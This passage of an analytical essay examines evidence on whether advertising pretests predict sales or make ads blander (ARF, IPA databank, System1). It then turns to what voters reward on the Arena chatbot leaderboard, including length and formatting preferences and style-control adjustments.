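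Haley and Baldinger list eight scores that did. Chance alone would usually produce fewer, but the eight overlap. Two are different ways of scoring the same liking question, and a third is based on whether viewers call the ad one of the best they have seen. If one of these scores does well by chance, the others probably will too.

The choice of pairs also made the pretests look better. The committee checked the sales results first and left out pairs in which the two ads had sold about equally well. Haley and Baldinger acknowledge that cases where a pretest finds a difference but sales show none are more common than cases with a clear sales winner, but the committee thought there was less to learn from them and had no money to study them. The project therefore measured how often pretests picked the ad that sold better, but not how often they named a winner when the ads sold about equally well.

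That gap means pretests can make advertising blander even when they forecast sales well. A brand manager might pretest ten pairs of ads, where only three pairs contain one ad that would sell better than the other. A measure that is right 87% of the time will probably pick the better seller in two or three of those three pairs. In the other seven, it will still score one ad higher, and managers usually run the higher scorer, however narrow its lead. If viewers slightly prefer safe ads, most of those seven choices will go to the safe ad. The brand's advertising will become blander, though its sales won't suffer and the pretest will keep its good record.

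The results may not carry over to advertising for shops, services, cars or new products, none of which the project included. For new products at least, recall may deserve more weight than it usually gets. In *What New-Product Marketers Should Know about Related Recall*, Willke reports that over ten years his forecasting company found recall scores a valid predictor of new brands' sales, because recall helps make people aware that the brand exists.

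### Rival readings of the evidence

Testing companies took up the liking result quickly, though with some doubts. Van Pelt, an executive at the testing firm Gallup & Robinson, expected arguments about whether a result from five pairs could be replicated, and worried about commercials that entertain viewers without involving the brand. His firm then tested eight commercials and found that people who liked an ad also tended to rate the brand highly, with a correlation of 0.66, while liking and recall were almost unrelated, at 0.13. Van Pelt suggested that liking might be persuasion "in the vernacular of the respondent", since it lets people express approval without feeling that someone is asking them to buy. If so, measures of liking and persuasion partly capture the same reaction, and choosing between them matters less than it seems. *Why Liking Matters*, by Dubitsky and Walker, reports a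 moderate correlation between liking and other measures in a large database of pretests, and recommends using them together.

Rossiter and Eagleson (1994) reanalyzed the data in *Conclusions from the ARF's Copy Research Validity Project*. Haley and Baldinger had declined to reject any measure, but Rossiter and Eagleson kept only those that were right at least 90% of the time and beat chance at the 10% level of significance. Most of the 35 failed. About half of the survivors involved liking and half did not, so they thought the project had overstated liking's importance. They added that liking also failed in later tests, and that persuasion measured before and after the ad seemed a better candidate for general use.

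The original five pairs offer little support for their recommendation. By Haley and Baldinger's count, the before-and-after persuasion measures were significantly right in at most 20% of cases, which is no better than chance, so the case for these measures depends on the later tests.

Another objection is that the people who liked the ads in the ARF project and the people who bought the products were different people in different towns. An ad could be popular with most viewers but sell mainly to a minority who were indifferent to it. That wouldn't matter to an advertiser who only wants to know which ad to run, but it would undermine the idea that liking an ad makes a person buy. Bergkvist and Rossiter (2005), in *Does ad likability in copy testing predict the ad's campaign performance?*, therefore followed individuals. They pretested four ads for different types of product, ran the ads in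 a simulated campaign, and then measured again what people thought of the brands. For all four ads, people who liked the ad in the pretest also thought better of the brand at that point, but their liking did not predict what they thought of it after the campaign.

One explanation is that people who are in a good mood, or who tend to give high marks, rate both the ad and the brand generously when asked about both in the same interview. The correlation would then reflect the interview more than any lasting effect of the ad. But Bergkvist and Rossiter used only four ads and measured opinions of brands rather than purchases. Their result casts more doubt on the explanation for the ARF finding than on the finding itself.

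Supporters of persuasion scores also cite sales evidence. In *Marketing Science Future*, a presentation for the Marketing Accountability Standards Board, Kuse (2010) collected results from earlier split-cable tests. Recall had predicted the correct sales result in 14 of 27 cases (52%), while the ARSgroup's raffle score, a before-and-after measure of persuasion, had been right 91% of the time. Much of the evidence for the raffle score, however, came from the company that sold it. Kuse also quotes a 1997 review that concluded that liking and recall had done no better than chance over 30 years. The review includes the ARF's studies in that record, although liking had been right in 13 of 15 comparisons in the ARF's Copy Research Validity Project.

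The largest body of split-cable evidence gives less support to persuasion scores. In *How TV-Advertising Works*, Lodish and colleagues (1995) analyzed 389 tests, some comparing different commercials and others different amounts of advertising. For 140 of them, the advertisers, agencies and networks that had paid for the tests filled out questionnaires about the ads and campaigns. Lodish and colleagues found no strong relationship between standard recall or persuasion scores and an ad's effect on sales.

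This is a broader test than the ARF project and probably closer to what advertisers face, but it doesn't flatly contradict the ARF's findings. In many of the 389 tests, the advertising seems to have made little difference. Lodish and colleagues found that increasing spending relative to competitors did not generally raise sales. If most campaigns barely move sales, even a good pretest has little to predict. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How and When Advertising Works*, the ads that did work raised sales by 18% on average. The ARF kept only pairs with clear differences in sales, where a valid measure is most likely to succeed. Lodish and colleagues' finding covers recall and persuasion, so it doesn't affect the ARF result on liking.

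### The best, the worst and the middle

WARC's *To pre-test or not to pre-test?* reports that Rachel Kennedy of the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute told a conference in Sydney that there was no consistent evidence that traditional pretests reliably predict sales. She said that some techniques pick out winners and losers but do poorly with average ads, and that "most ads fall there".

Figures from people who sell pretests fit her description rather well. In *Effectiveness and Efficiency of TV's Brand-Building Power*, Findley, Johnson and colleagues (2020) studied a test much like the ARSgroup's raffle. One of them worked for MSW Research, which runs the test. They compared how far an ad shifted viewers' choice of brand in the test with how the brand's market share changed once the ad was running.

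| Shift in brand choice in the test (points) | Average change in market share (points) | Brands that held or gained share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | −0.1 | 52% |
| 3.5–4.9 | +0.1 | 60% |
| 5.0–6.9 | +0.3 | 68% |
| 7.0–11.9 | +0.8 | 83% |
| 12.0–15.9 | +1.8 | 98% |
| 16.0–20.9 | +2.3 | 100% |
| 21.0 or more | +5.1 | 100% |

An ad that scores 15 is very likely to help the brand, but it is much less clear whether an ad that scores 4 will, and most ads seem to score low. Kuse lists the results for 85 American and Canadian commercials that went through the ARSgroup's test twice. The first time, 68 of them scored below 7. The margin of error was typically one or two points in either direction, and one ad's score fell from 7.6 to 0.8. A manager choosing between an ad that scored 3 and one that scored 4 is therefore mostly choosing at random.

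The table can't show how well the test chooses between two ads for the same brand, because a brand with an exciting new product may get both a high score and a rising share whichever commercial it runs. The ARF project avoided that problem by using pairs of ads for the same brand.

Kantar, which now sells Millward Brown's Link test, published a newer check of its own, *Can ad testing really predict sales impact?* (Southgate, 2022). It combined 970 cases from 27 markets and used statistical models to separate the effect of each ad from other factors, such as spending. Ads with high scores typically brought 33% more sales than an average ad, and ads with low scores brought 27% fewer. These differences are large if the models are right, but they too are between the ends of the scale.

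Kennedy makes one exception to her caution about pretests. She advises advertisers to test any ad that is supposed to be funny, because marketers are "notoriously bad" at judging whether other people will laugh. The ARF results are consistent with this advice. In 47% of the comparisons, viewers were significantly more likely to call the better-selling ad "funny or clever", one of the stronger results in the study. A pretest can reduce the risk of a joke falling flat without steering the brand toward something duller, which is awkward for people who think that pretests kill bold ideas.

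The value of a pretest also depends on what managers would do without one. In *Predictive Validity of Evidence-Based Persuasion Principles*, Armstrong, Du and colleagues (2016) asked people to predict which of two print ads for the same product readers had remembered better the next day. Across 96 pairs, people with some advertising experience were right 55% of the time and novices 54%. Pretests in which people said how likely they were to look into or buy the product were right 57% of the time. The most accurate method was a checklist of 195 persuasion principles that Armstrong had compiled. With five trained raters per pair, its predictions were right 75% of the time.

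On these numbers a pretest barely improves on an expert's guess. But the study tried to predict recall, which had little to do with brand ratings in Van Pelt's data, so questions about buying had little chance of predicting it. *Predicting what?*, a reply to the study, defends the choice of recall by arguing that sales fluctuate too much to detect the small effect of a single ad. That is a fair point about most campaigns and helps explain why ARF needed so long to find five usable pairs. Recall still isn't a good substitute for sales, though, if people can remember an ad without wanting the product.

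### Faces, brains and attention

Since 2010 or so, many testing companies have moved from asking viewers questions to measuring their faces, eyes and bodies. This could help with the critics' complaint that people can't explain how an ad affects them, but the evidence that it forecasts sales is mixed. Netimperative's *Mars "emotions" study shows which ads sell with 75% accuracy* (2017) describes a study by Mars and the technology company Realeyes, which used webcams to analyze the faces of 22,334 people watching 149 ads. The method distinguished ads with a high sales effect from ads with little or none 75% of the time. The study again compared extremes, and Realeyes sells the method. *The value of consumer neuroscience research for contemporary marketing knowledge* cites a study in which brain scans were better than viewers' answers at explaining differences in how strongly sales responded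 to advertising, though few advertisers are likely to scan the brains of 400 people for each commercial.

ARF has returned to the question with a study of attention measures. *The Advertising Research Foundation Unveils Findings From Attention Measurement Validation Initiative* (2024) reports on 12 companies that measured the same 32 ads with surveys, eye tracking, facial coding and other methods. The results from the two companies that used surveys agreed fairly well, but results from different methods often differed from each other and from the advertisers' own assessments of how well the ads had worked.

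According to a commentary on MediaVillage, the best company's scores explained 12% of the variation in the advertisers' assessments. Where an advertiser's goal was sales and the company claimed to predict sales, the figure was below 1%. All 12 companies underrated the most successful ad, by 20% to 70%, and all but one overrated an ad that performed poorly.

The commentator, who sells a rival measure, contrasts that 12% with the 90% or better that some measures achieved in the Copy Research Validity Project. The two figures aren't comparable. A measure that explains 12% of the variation has a correlation of about 0.35 and, under standard statistical assumptions, would pick the better of two randomly chosen ads about 61% of the time. The ARF pairs were not randomly chosen, since each contained a clear winner. The attention companies did worse than liking had, but by less than the commentary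 suggests. They were also tested against a vaguer measure of success, because the advertisers rated each ad on a four-point scale, whereas the earlier project had recorded purchases.

In the latest phase, ARF followed four national campaigns across television, online video, social media and display ads. ARF (2026) found no simple relationship between the attention a channel received and how much the campaign improved recall or awareness of the brand. High attention didn't always bring the largest gains, and channels that got little attention sometimes produced worthwhile gains when the advertiser bought enough exposure.

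## British award campaigns with and without pretesting

A pretest could rank ads correctly and still make advertising worse overall. If agencies write every script with the test in mind, for example, the advertiser may pick the best of several timid ads. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to compare pretested campaigns with untested ones. The best-known comparison uses case studies that British agencies and advertisers entered for the IPA's effectiveness awards.

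### The databank and the first warning

Entrants write up how a campaign worked and what it achieved. They also give the IPA confidential details about the brand's market, the campaign's aims and its results, which the IPA keeps in a databank. Les Binet of the agency group DDB and the marketing consultant Peter Field analyzed 880 of these cases in *Marketing in the Era of Accountability* (2007).

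Few entries included profit figures, so Binet and Field calculated the percentage that reported a "very large" effect on at least one business result, such as profit, market share or price sensitivity (how readily customers leave when the price rises). They called this the effectiveness success rate. It was lower for pretested campaigns, and in an article for The Marketing Society they warned that pretesting "probably actually reduces effectiveness".

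They pointed out that many pretests predict how well an ad will stand out. In the databank, standing out was one of the poorest predictors of business success, so even an accurate forecast of it would have little use. They also found that emotional campaigns were more profitable than "rational" ones, which mainly give information, although rational campaigns were more common. They suggested that companies may prefer rational campaigns because the early effects are easier to measure.

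### What 124 campaigns can show

Some market researchers did not accept this. For the older cases, Binet and Field had inferred that a campaign was pretested if its entry mentioned a test, so they could have counted successful pretested campaigns as untested when the entries left the test out. Field replied in a post for WARC that entrants had no reason to omit persuasive evidence unless the campaign had failed its test. By then, the IPA had begun asking every entrant about pretesting. Among the 124 recent campaigns with a definite answer, 21% of those not pretested had reached the top level of profit growth, compared with 13% of those pretested.

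Field does not give the size of each group. If the 124 campaigns split evenly, about 13 of 62 untested campaigns and 8 of 62 tested ones reached the top level. The gap of 8 percentage points then has a standard error of nearly 7, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points in favor of testing to 21 points against it. If testing made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 8 points, Field would have needed about 340 campaigns in each group.

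Field acknowledged that the new result was less unfavourable to pretesting than the old one, but still thought pretesting appeared to reduce the chance of high profit growth. The 124 cases alone are too few to support this, or Field's further claim that most of the successful pretested campaigns owed their success to tracking (surveying the public while a campaign runs). On an even split, "most" would mean five or more of eight campaigns.

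### Better at six months, worse after two years

In a larger study, *The long and the short of it* (2013), Binet and Field analyzed 996 campaigns for 700 brands and separated short-term results from long-term ones. The table shows the difference in the percentage of campaigns reporting very large sales effects.

| | Up to 6 months | 1 year | 2 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretested minus not pretested | +10 points | −7 points | −10 points |
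| Tracked minus not tracked | −7 points | +9 points | +31 points |

Binet and Field's explanation is that a rational message gives sales a large boost that soon disappears, while an emotional ad has a smaller immediate effect that fades slowly, so repeated exposures build on one another and strengthen the brand. The profit figures fit this explanation. Among one-year campaigns, 13% of emotional ones and 10% of rational ones reported very large profit effects. Among campaigns of three years or more, the figures were 43% and 23%. A test that measures how persuasive people find an ad right after watching it would therefore tend to select ads whose effects come quickly and fade.

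In the same WARC post, Field drew on the researcher Alastair Goode to explain why older tests might miss emotional effects. Goode distinguishes explicit communication, the ideas viewers know they got from the ad, from implicit communication, which changes how they see the brand without their noticing. Goode's company, Cogresearch, asks people what they associate with a brand and then shows them the ad. The next day, it asks what they associate with the brand now and what they associated with it before. A viewer might call a bank cold on Monday and on Tuesday remember having always found it fairly friendly. That viewer could not have reported the change of opinion because they didn't know it had happened. Cogresearch, which sells its own test, found that traditional tests favored explicit ads.

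By this explanation, older pretests may have favored ads that make a clear claim, which can be dull but can also be loud and irritating. A Unilever study cited by WARC found that relying on recall risked rewarding campaigns that were "boring, ordinary and even unlikeable". This partly supports the critics, but a test that rewards unlikeable ads isn't selecting inoffensive ones.

Binet and Field also grouped different campaigns by the length of time they covered, rather than following the same campaigns over time. Companies usually keep a campaign going because it seems to be working, so some of the difference between the table's columns may come from which campaigns lasted.

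### What else could explain the gap

Advertisers rarely enter flops for awards, so the databank is a poor place to look for the main benefit of pretesting, which is preventing flops. Suppose that of every 100 untested campaigns, 20 do brilliantly, 40 do fairly well and 40 flop, and that testing turns half of the flops into moderate successes. Of every 100 tested campaigns, 20 will then do brilliantly, 60 will do fairly well and 20 will flop. If advertisers enter everything except the flops, the databank will contain 60 untested campaigns, of which 33% did brilliantly, and 80 tested ones, of which 25% did. Testing will look harmful even though it prevented 20 flops and made no campaign worse.

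Cautious companies also complicate the comparison, because a company where many managers have to approve an ad may be more likely both to pay for a pretest and to choose safe work, with or without the test. Martin Beverley, former chief strategy officer at the agency Adam & Eve/DDB, told Campaign in *Is pre-testing a 'no-brainer'?* (2025) that pretesting is popular partly because clients work in complex organizations "with lots of stakeholders".

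Brand size could bias the comparison in either direction, because big brands can more easily afford tests. They have less room to gain market share, which would make testing look less effective. But Hurman (2022) notes in *How brands shrink* that they also get more from their advertising than small brands do, which would make testing look more effective.

The tracking figures are a reason to be cautious about all such comparisons. Among long campaigns, the share with very large sales effects was 31 points higher with tracking than without. Tracking can improve a campaign only if someone acts on the results, and that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Companies probably track the campaigns they consider important and keep running, and tracking gives them more evidence to put in an award entry. If factors like these explain most of the 31-point gap, they could also explain the 10-point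 gap for pretesting.

People hoping to win a prize supplied the business results. McIntyre (2019), in *Ritson*, lists self-reporting among the common criticisms of Binet and Field, along with funding from the television industry and a sample of award-winning or big British campaigns. Byron Sharp, who was skeptical about Cadbury's "Gorilla", objects that award databases are not representative samples. Hurman calls that a fair distinction but notes that many of Binet and Field's conclusions agree with those of Sharp's institute.

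One seller of pretests accepted that tested campaigns had done worse. Sheridan (2019), in *Selling Creative Research Short?*, reports that the research company Ipsos compared the pretest scores of 102 ads for 37 brands with changes in how people felt about the brands over at least six months. On average, opinion of the brand improved after high-scoring ads, hardly changed after middling ones and got worse after low-scoring ones. Sheridan therefore suspected that companies were misusing the scores, and warned against treating them as a "go/no go system". Alan Hedges had said much the same 45 years earlier. However, Ipsos tested every ad in its study, so the results can't show whether testing led companies to choose better or worse ads than they would have without it.

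### Field's change of position

By 2024 Field had become a supporter of pretesting. In *Pre-testing Has Transformed Marketing Effectiveness*, Field (2024) argued that the older tests had deserved their bad record but that newer ones measure emotion. Field named BrainJuicer, now System1, as the pioneer of the newer tests.

System1 asks people to watch an ad on their own and report how they feel, what comes to mind and which brand the ad is for. According to Meier's *The Spike is Right* (2026), it turns the answers into a Star rating (1 to 5 or more), which forecasts long-term growth from viewers' emotional response, and a Spike rating (1.0 to 1.33 or more), which forecasts sales in the first 8 to 10 weeks. Screenvoice's *Award-winning campaigns are more likely to use quantitative pre-testing* (2024) gives the figures from Field's analysis of the databank.

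| Share of campaigns | 1998 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, pretested | 33% | 60% |
| Emotional, not pretested | 42% | 53% |
| Very large growth in market share, pretested | 30–33% | 30–33% |
| Very large growth in market share, not pretested | 39% | 26% |
| Very large growth in pricing power, pretested | 4% | 10% |
| Very large growth in pricing power, not pretested | 9% | 4% |

The pattern reversed, but on market share this was entirely because untested campaigns did worse. Pretested campaigns did about as well at the end as at the beginning. Perhaps advertising became less effective in general and testing protected the companies that used it. Or a different sort of advertiser may now go without tests, such as a small brand running short online campaigns. Emotion can't fully explain the reversal, because untested campaigns also became more emotional, yet their results got worse.

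The figures for pricing power, a brand's ability to charge more without losing customers, fit Field's account better because the tested campaigns improved. They involve few campaigns, though. Screenvoice gives no sample sizes, but in a group of 200 a rise from 4% to 10% would mean 12 more successes. All the objections to the earlier comparison, which made testing look bad, also apply to this one.

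Field has also worked with System1. The 2024 column discloses that he took part in the study that validated BrainJuicer's method on IPA cases, which appears to be the comparison of 18 television ads that Wood described. BrainJuicer later tried the method on four Canadian ads that had won awards for sales, each paired with a competitor's ad. The emotional measure correctly identified the winners, while most of the competitors' ads scored better on persuasion. This result is encouraging, but four pairs are weak evidence.

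The connections have continued. The IPA lists System1 among the sponsors of its 2024 effectiveness awards, and Ads of Brands' *The Cure for Dull Advertising* (2026) announces a report on dull ads by System1, with Field and the IPA as partners. Field was open about taking part in the validation, and these ties don't make the figures wrong. But much of the evidence for emotional testing comes from a small group of people who work together, so an independent check would be valuable.

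### Ritson's "no-brainer" and the Sky check

Field was supporting the marketing professor Mark Ritson, whose Mini MBA column *Pre-testing ads is not divisive, it's a no-brainer* is probably the most combative defense of pretesting. Ritson had once sided with companies that did their research first and then trusted their agencies, but he changed his mind because the tests improved. Companies can now test an animated version that resembles the final commercial instead of a few sketches, show it to a representative sample instead of a small group in a room, and get results within hours. A test costs thousands and the airtime costs millions, so even a modest improvement in the choice of ads would pay for the test.

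Ritson's main evidence comes from Sky, the British broadcaster, which had more than four years of sales models estimating what each of its ads had achieved. Sky asked System1 to rate the old ads, multiplied each prediction by what it had spent showing the ad, and compared the results with its own estimates. Ritson reports a "near-perfect correlation" but doesn't give the figure or the number of ads.

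An advertiser that checks a test against its own records is a more credible source than a company selling the test, but multiplying ratings by spending makes Sky's result hard to interpret. Ads with more money behind them usually sell more, whatever their quality, so spending raises both the prediction and the outcome. The best Spike ratings are only about a third higher than the worst, while a company may spend ten times as much on one ad as on another. If Sky used Spike ratings, an ad rated 1.3 with £1 million of spending would get a prediction of 1.3, and an ad rated 1.0 with £10 million would get 10. The predictions could then match the sales estimates closely even if the ratings were worthless. Star ratings vary more, so they would affect the predictions more, but the same problem remains.

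Sky would need to compare the correlation with the one for spending alone. A testing company did this for breakfast cereals and published the result in Greenbook (2018). Spending alone had a correlation of 0.54 with brands' growth over the next six months, and adding the test scores raised it to 0.84. That suggests the scores added information, at least for one type of product, though the figures come from the company selling the test. System1 claims less for its Star rating. Its *Test Your Ad* says that the rating and a measure of advertising spending together predict up to 48% of brand growth, but doesn't say how much of that comes from the rating.

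Sky now pretests around 400 commercials a year. For Christmas 2023 it tested animated versions of six ideas for its film channel, and the clear winner was a simple sequence of great movie moments. Ritson calls it the "least flashy, least complicated proposal" and says the team had been sure it needed something more eye-catching. He presents this as a success for testing, but a critic could say the test chose the safest idea. Sky dropped the other five ideas, so there are no sales figures to compare.

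Ritson admits that an ad occasionally tests badly and then succeeds, but counters with a rhetorical "999 other examples" in which the test was right. He also writes that winners at Cannes, the industry's main festival of creative work, usually do worse than average ads. Binet and Field found the opposite in 2013. In their sample, campaigns with creative awards gained about nine times as much market share as others, relative to how heavily they advertised. But the sample left out creative prizewinners that nobody thought successful enough to enter for an effectiveness award, so it probably overstates how well creative work performs.

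Feldwick, in *The Feldwick Factor*, was more cautious than either side. Feldwick accepted that pretested campaigns had won fewer IPA awards and thought pretests were less reliable than their sellers implied, but added that little public information existed on how often the tests rejected good ads or passed bad ones.

### The dancing ads

Even a test that forecasts sales well could make ads more alike. In spring 2024, Max Keane of the agency VCCP complained in *Is pre-testing resulting in a procession of paint-by-numbers dance ads?* about commercials in which someone tries the product and dances with joy. He blamed pretests, though a colleague blamed TikTok. Keane argued that agencies had learned what scores well, so they avoided sad stories and strings of short scenes, aimed for joy as fast as possible, and identified the brand in the first frame. He compared the result to cars that look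 the same because their designers all used a wind tunnel to reduce drag.

This complaint is about uniformity. A test of emotion could make ads more alike even if it avoids the older fault of favoring ads that nobody minds. System1 defines dull work as work that produces no emotional response, so such ads should get low ratings. But if joy is the easiest way to get a high rating, every agency has a reason to aim for it.

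Keane calls the idea a hunch and doesn't count dancing ads. To check it, researchers could measure how varied ads were before and after a group of companies started testing, and compare the change with that at companies that never tested. They would also need to allow for fashion, since dancing spreads easily without pretesting.

In *The best and wurst of pre-testing*, Andrew Tindall of System1 (2024) accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that research can encourage a "paint by numbers" approach in the wrong hands. Tindall said years of research show that dogs make ads more effective, but wouldn't advise every client to use one. Tindall also showed one campaign to marketers and ordinary consumers, and the marketers' emotions changed twice as often while they watched. Marketers watch ads so closely that they may tire of dancing in ads long before the public does.

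System1's *A World Without Pre-Testing* cites two British ads, for Aldi and for Marks and Spencer, as proof that the company's principles leave room for variety. It says the ads are very different, although both got 5.9 stars and share nearly all the features System1 recommends, such as a story that develops, dialogue and melodic music. A critic could reasonably use the same pair to argue that advertisers are all following the same formula.

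High ratings also often go to ads that people already know. Ads of Brands' *System1* (2025) reports that the leading Christmas ad that year was a repeat of Amazon's "Joy Ride", also with 5.9 stars, and that Heathrow had brought back the bears from its 2016 ad. The test may favor familiar things, or companies may just bring back ads that the public loved the first time. The difference matters little to an advertiser that wants steady sales, but if familiarity itself raises the score, a new idea starts at a disadvantage.

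A pretest can miss objections to how an ad was made. Coca-Cola's 2024 Christmas commercial scored highly in pretesting, Screenvoice reports, but drew sharp criticism on social media once people understood that it was AI-generated. The strategist Guy Murphy suggested that AI had shown it could reproduce a formula, which is different from creating a new campaign.

AI may also change when companies test. NTU's *Why creative quality needs a rethink in the age of GenAI* (2026) summarizes an argument by Ramanathan Vythilingam of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Companies can now make thousands of ads, too many to pretest with viewers, so Vythilingam proposes that they use AI to assess every ad after it goes live and compare the assessments with business results. Vythilingam gives no figures on how well this works. It could provide sales data on large numbers of ads that ran and scored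 badly, which the pretest studies lack. But Vythilingam also wants companies to use the system to check that their teams follow "proven creative best practices", and if many companies enforce the same practices, their ads will probably become more alike.

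## What voters reward on the Arena chatbot leaderboard

Visitors to Arena vote before they learn which chatbots wrote the two answers, so a famous name can't win their votes. They also ask their own questions, whereas a pretest audience watches what the advertiser shows it. But they aren't recruited to represent the public, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe them as a self-selected group interested in comparing AI. Of the 1.26 million votes they studied, from May 2023 to August 2024, 22% came from the most active 1% of voters, and 57% were on requests in English. (Voters in the data are identified by network address, so one "voter" can be a whole household.) Arena has grown a great deal since then, and in June 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

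### The traits of winning answers

Findeis and colleagues took 10,000 English Arena conversations from June to August 2024 and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label each pair of answers on 40 traits. They then calculated each trait's strength, which reflects how often the answers differed on the trait and how consistently voters favored the answer with more of it.

| The answer that … | Pairs where the answers differ | Votes it won | Strength |
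|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 96% | 58% | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 30% | 68% | 0.11 |
| makes more confident statements | 43% | 62% | 0.10 |
| is more creative and original | 22% | 65% | 0.07 |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | 27% | 41% | −0.05 |
| has a more avoidant tone | 11% | 17% | −0.07 |
| is more concise | 47% | 40% | −0.09 |

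The vote shares exclude ties and are calculated from the agreement figures Findeis and colleagues give. Most of these preferences are weak. The wordier answer lost 42% of the time, and verbosity ranks near the top mostly because nearly every pair differs in length. Votes were more lopsided when the answers differed in accuracy or originality, but fewer pairs differed in those ways.

If bland means hedged or evasive, little of this fits the complaint that voters prefer bland answers. Voters leaned against both traits, and an answer that refused the request won only about one vote in eight. In the 70 pairs where Gemini judged one answer more offensive, that answer won 87% of the votes. The milder answer may often have been a refusal, so voters didn't necessarily enjoy being offended. A long answer full of headings can be very dull, though, and none of the 40 traits measures dullness.

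These are correlations, and some of the labels are unreliable. Two of the researchers labeled 101 pairs themselves on ten of the traits. Gemini agreed with them 95% of the time about which answer was more verbose but only 64% of the time about which was more factually correct. Gemini also tended to call the same answers correct, confident, long and well formatted, so voters' apparent preference for accuracy may partly be a preference for answers that *look* accurate. Creativity and admitting uncertainty were not among the ten traits. The creativity label depends heavily on which AI applies it. When Findeis and colleagues compared answers from Claude Sonnet 4 with answers from GPT-4o, Sonnet's creativity strength was 0.12 using Gemini's labels and 0.46 using Claude Haiku 4.5's.

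Training can amplify weak preferences. If voters favor the longer of two answers 58–42, training at β = 0.1 could take a model from giving both equally often to giving the longer one about 96 times for every 4 of the shorter.

### Experts, an AI judge and touchier subjects

People who vote on Arena for fun might have different tastes from people whom researchers ask to judge carefully, so Findeis and colleagues ran the same analysis on MultiPref, a set of 10,000 conversations. Two experts, two non-experts and an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, each chose between the answers in every conversation. All of them preferred longer and more structured answers. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for the AI judge. For structured formatting, it was 0.22 to 0.23 among experts, 0.25 to 0.26 among non-experts and 0.29 for the AI judge. Findeis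 and colleagues suggest that the AI judge and the non-experts may rely on simpler rules of thumb. But experts still had most of the same preference for length, so hiring better-qualified raters would reduce it only a little.

A third dataset, PRISM, has about 8,000 conversations, mainly on controversial and value-laden subjects.

| Strength of … | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| more verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
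| more polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| more formal language | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| more casual language | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| more ethical considerations | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| more creative and original | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| more avoidant tone | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| admits uncertainty more | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

PRISM comes closest to what critics of preference tests would expect. Its raters preferred polite, formal answers that brought up ethics, and they didn't care for casual language. They also disliked offensive answers, as the MultiPref raters did, though few pairs in either dataset differed in offensiveness. But the PRISM raters valued good manners more than caution. They marked down evasion and liked confident statements about as much as Arena's voters did.

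It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the raters and how much from the topics. The same person may want a more careful tone when asking about abortion than when asking for a spreadsheet formula. A chatbot trained on a mixture of such votes could end up answering the spreadsheet question in the tone that suits the abortion question.

### How much length matters

Voters' preference for longer answers is the most thoroughly documented. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analyzed nearly 50,000 Arena conversations and found that preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Preferred answers were also somewhat more likely to contain exclamation marks.

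To test the effect of formatting by itself, Zhang and colleagues copied answers that had bold text, lists or other formatting and removed it from the copies. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text about 90% of the time. This is much better evidence that formatting causes the preference than a correlation would be, though people might react less strongly than an AI judge. When they added pairs that favored lists to a reward model's training data, making up just 0.7% of it, the model's preference for an answer with a list rose from 51% to 77.5%.

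People may have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. It can include a step that a shorter one omits, give an example, or cover a second reading of an ambiguous question. A vote doesn't record whether the extra words were useful, so it is difficult to correct the ratings.

### Adjusting the ratings for style

LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, introduced an adjustment called style control in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that they added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. With length alone, the formula becomes

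P(chatbot 1 beats chatbot 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*₂ − *s*₁ − γ*z*)),

where *z* is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Dividing by the sum makes a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520. The computer estimates γ, the effect of length, from the votes at the same time as it estimates the chatbots' scores. A chatbot that wins only as often as its long answers would predict gets no credit for those wins.

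Length had by far the largest effect in the 2024 estimates, with a coefficient of 0.249, while none of the other three features was above 0.031. Between two equally good chatbots, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation would win about 56% of votes. Adjusting for all four features changed the rankings noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

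So style did help some chatbots rank above others that voters might otherwise have preferred. But the adjusted rating measures substance imperfectly. Li and colleagues point out that longer answers may also be better, for example when a chatbot works through a reasoning problem step by step. The adjustment would then take away deserved credit. It can also miss kinds of style that nobody has counted, such as flattery or a confident tone.

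Chen, Chiang and colleagues on Arena's team next introduced a sentiment control, described in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, to separate a chatbot's tone from its substance. They had noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. In the 2024 votes that Findeis and colleagues analyzed, tone mattered much less than length, with a strength of 0.03 for enthusiasm, 0.02 for expressing emotion, 0.02 for complimenting the user's question and zero for emojis. These averages could still hide a large advantage for a chatbot far more effusive than its rivals, as an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 was in 2025.

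Companies don't have to give voters the style they reward. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 Arena requests to ten newer chatbots and compared the answers with GPT-4o's. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat was almost always terser than GPT-4o, with a verbosity score of −0.85, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to be more verbose, with a score of 0.59. The two moved in opposite directions, which suggests that votes aren't pushing every company toward the same long, heavily formatted answer.

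### What the votes predict

An advertiser can compare pretest scores with sales. Chatbots have no single equivalent of sales, so researchers usually compare votes with benchmarks, standard tests with their own scoring. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for ten chatbots that ten AI agents had trained from the same base model. Visitors to a conference and to a website compared the chatbots blind, much as they would on Arena, and cast 1,291 valid votes.

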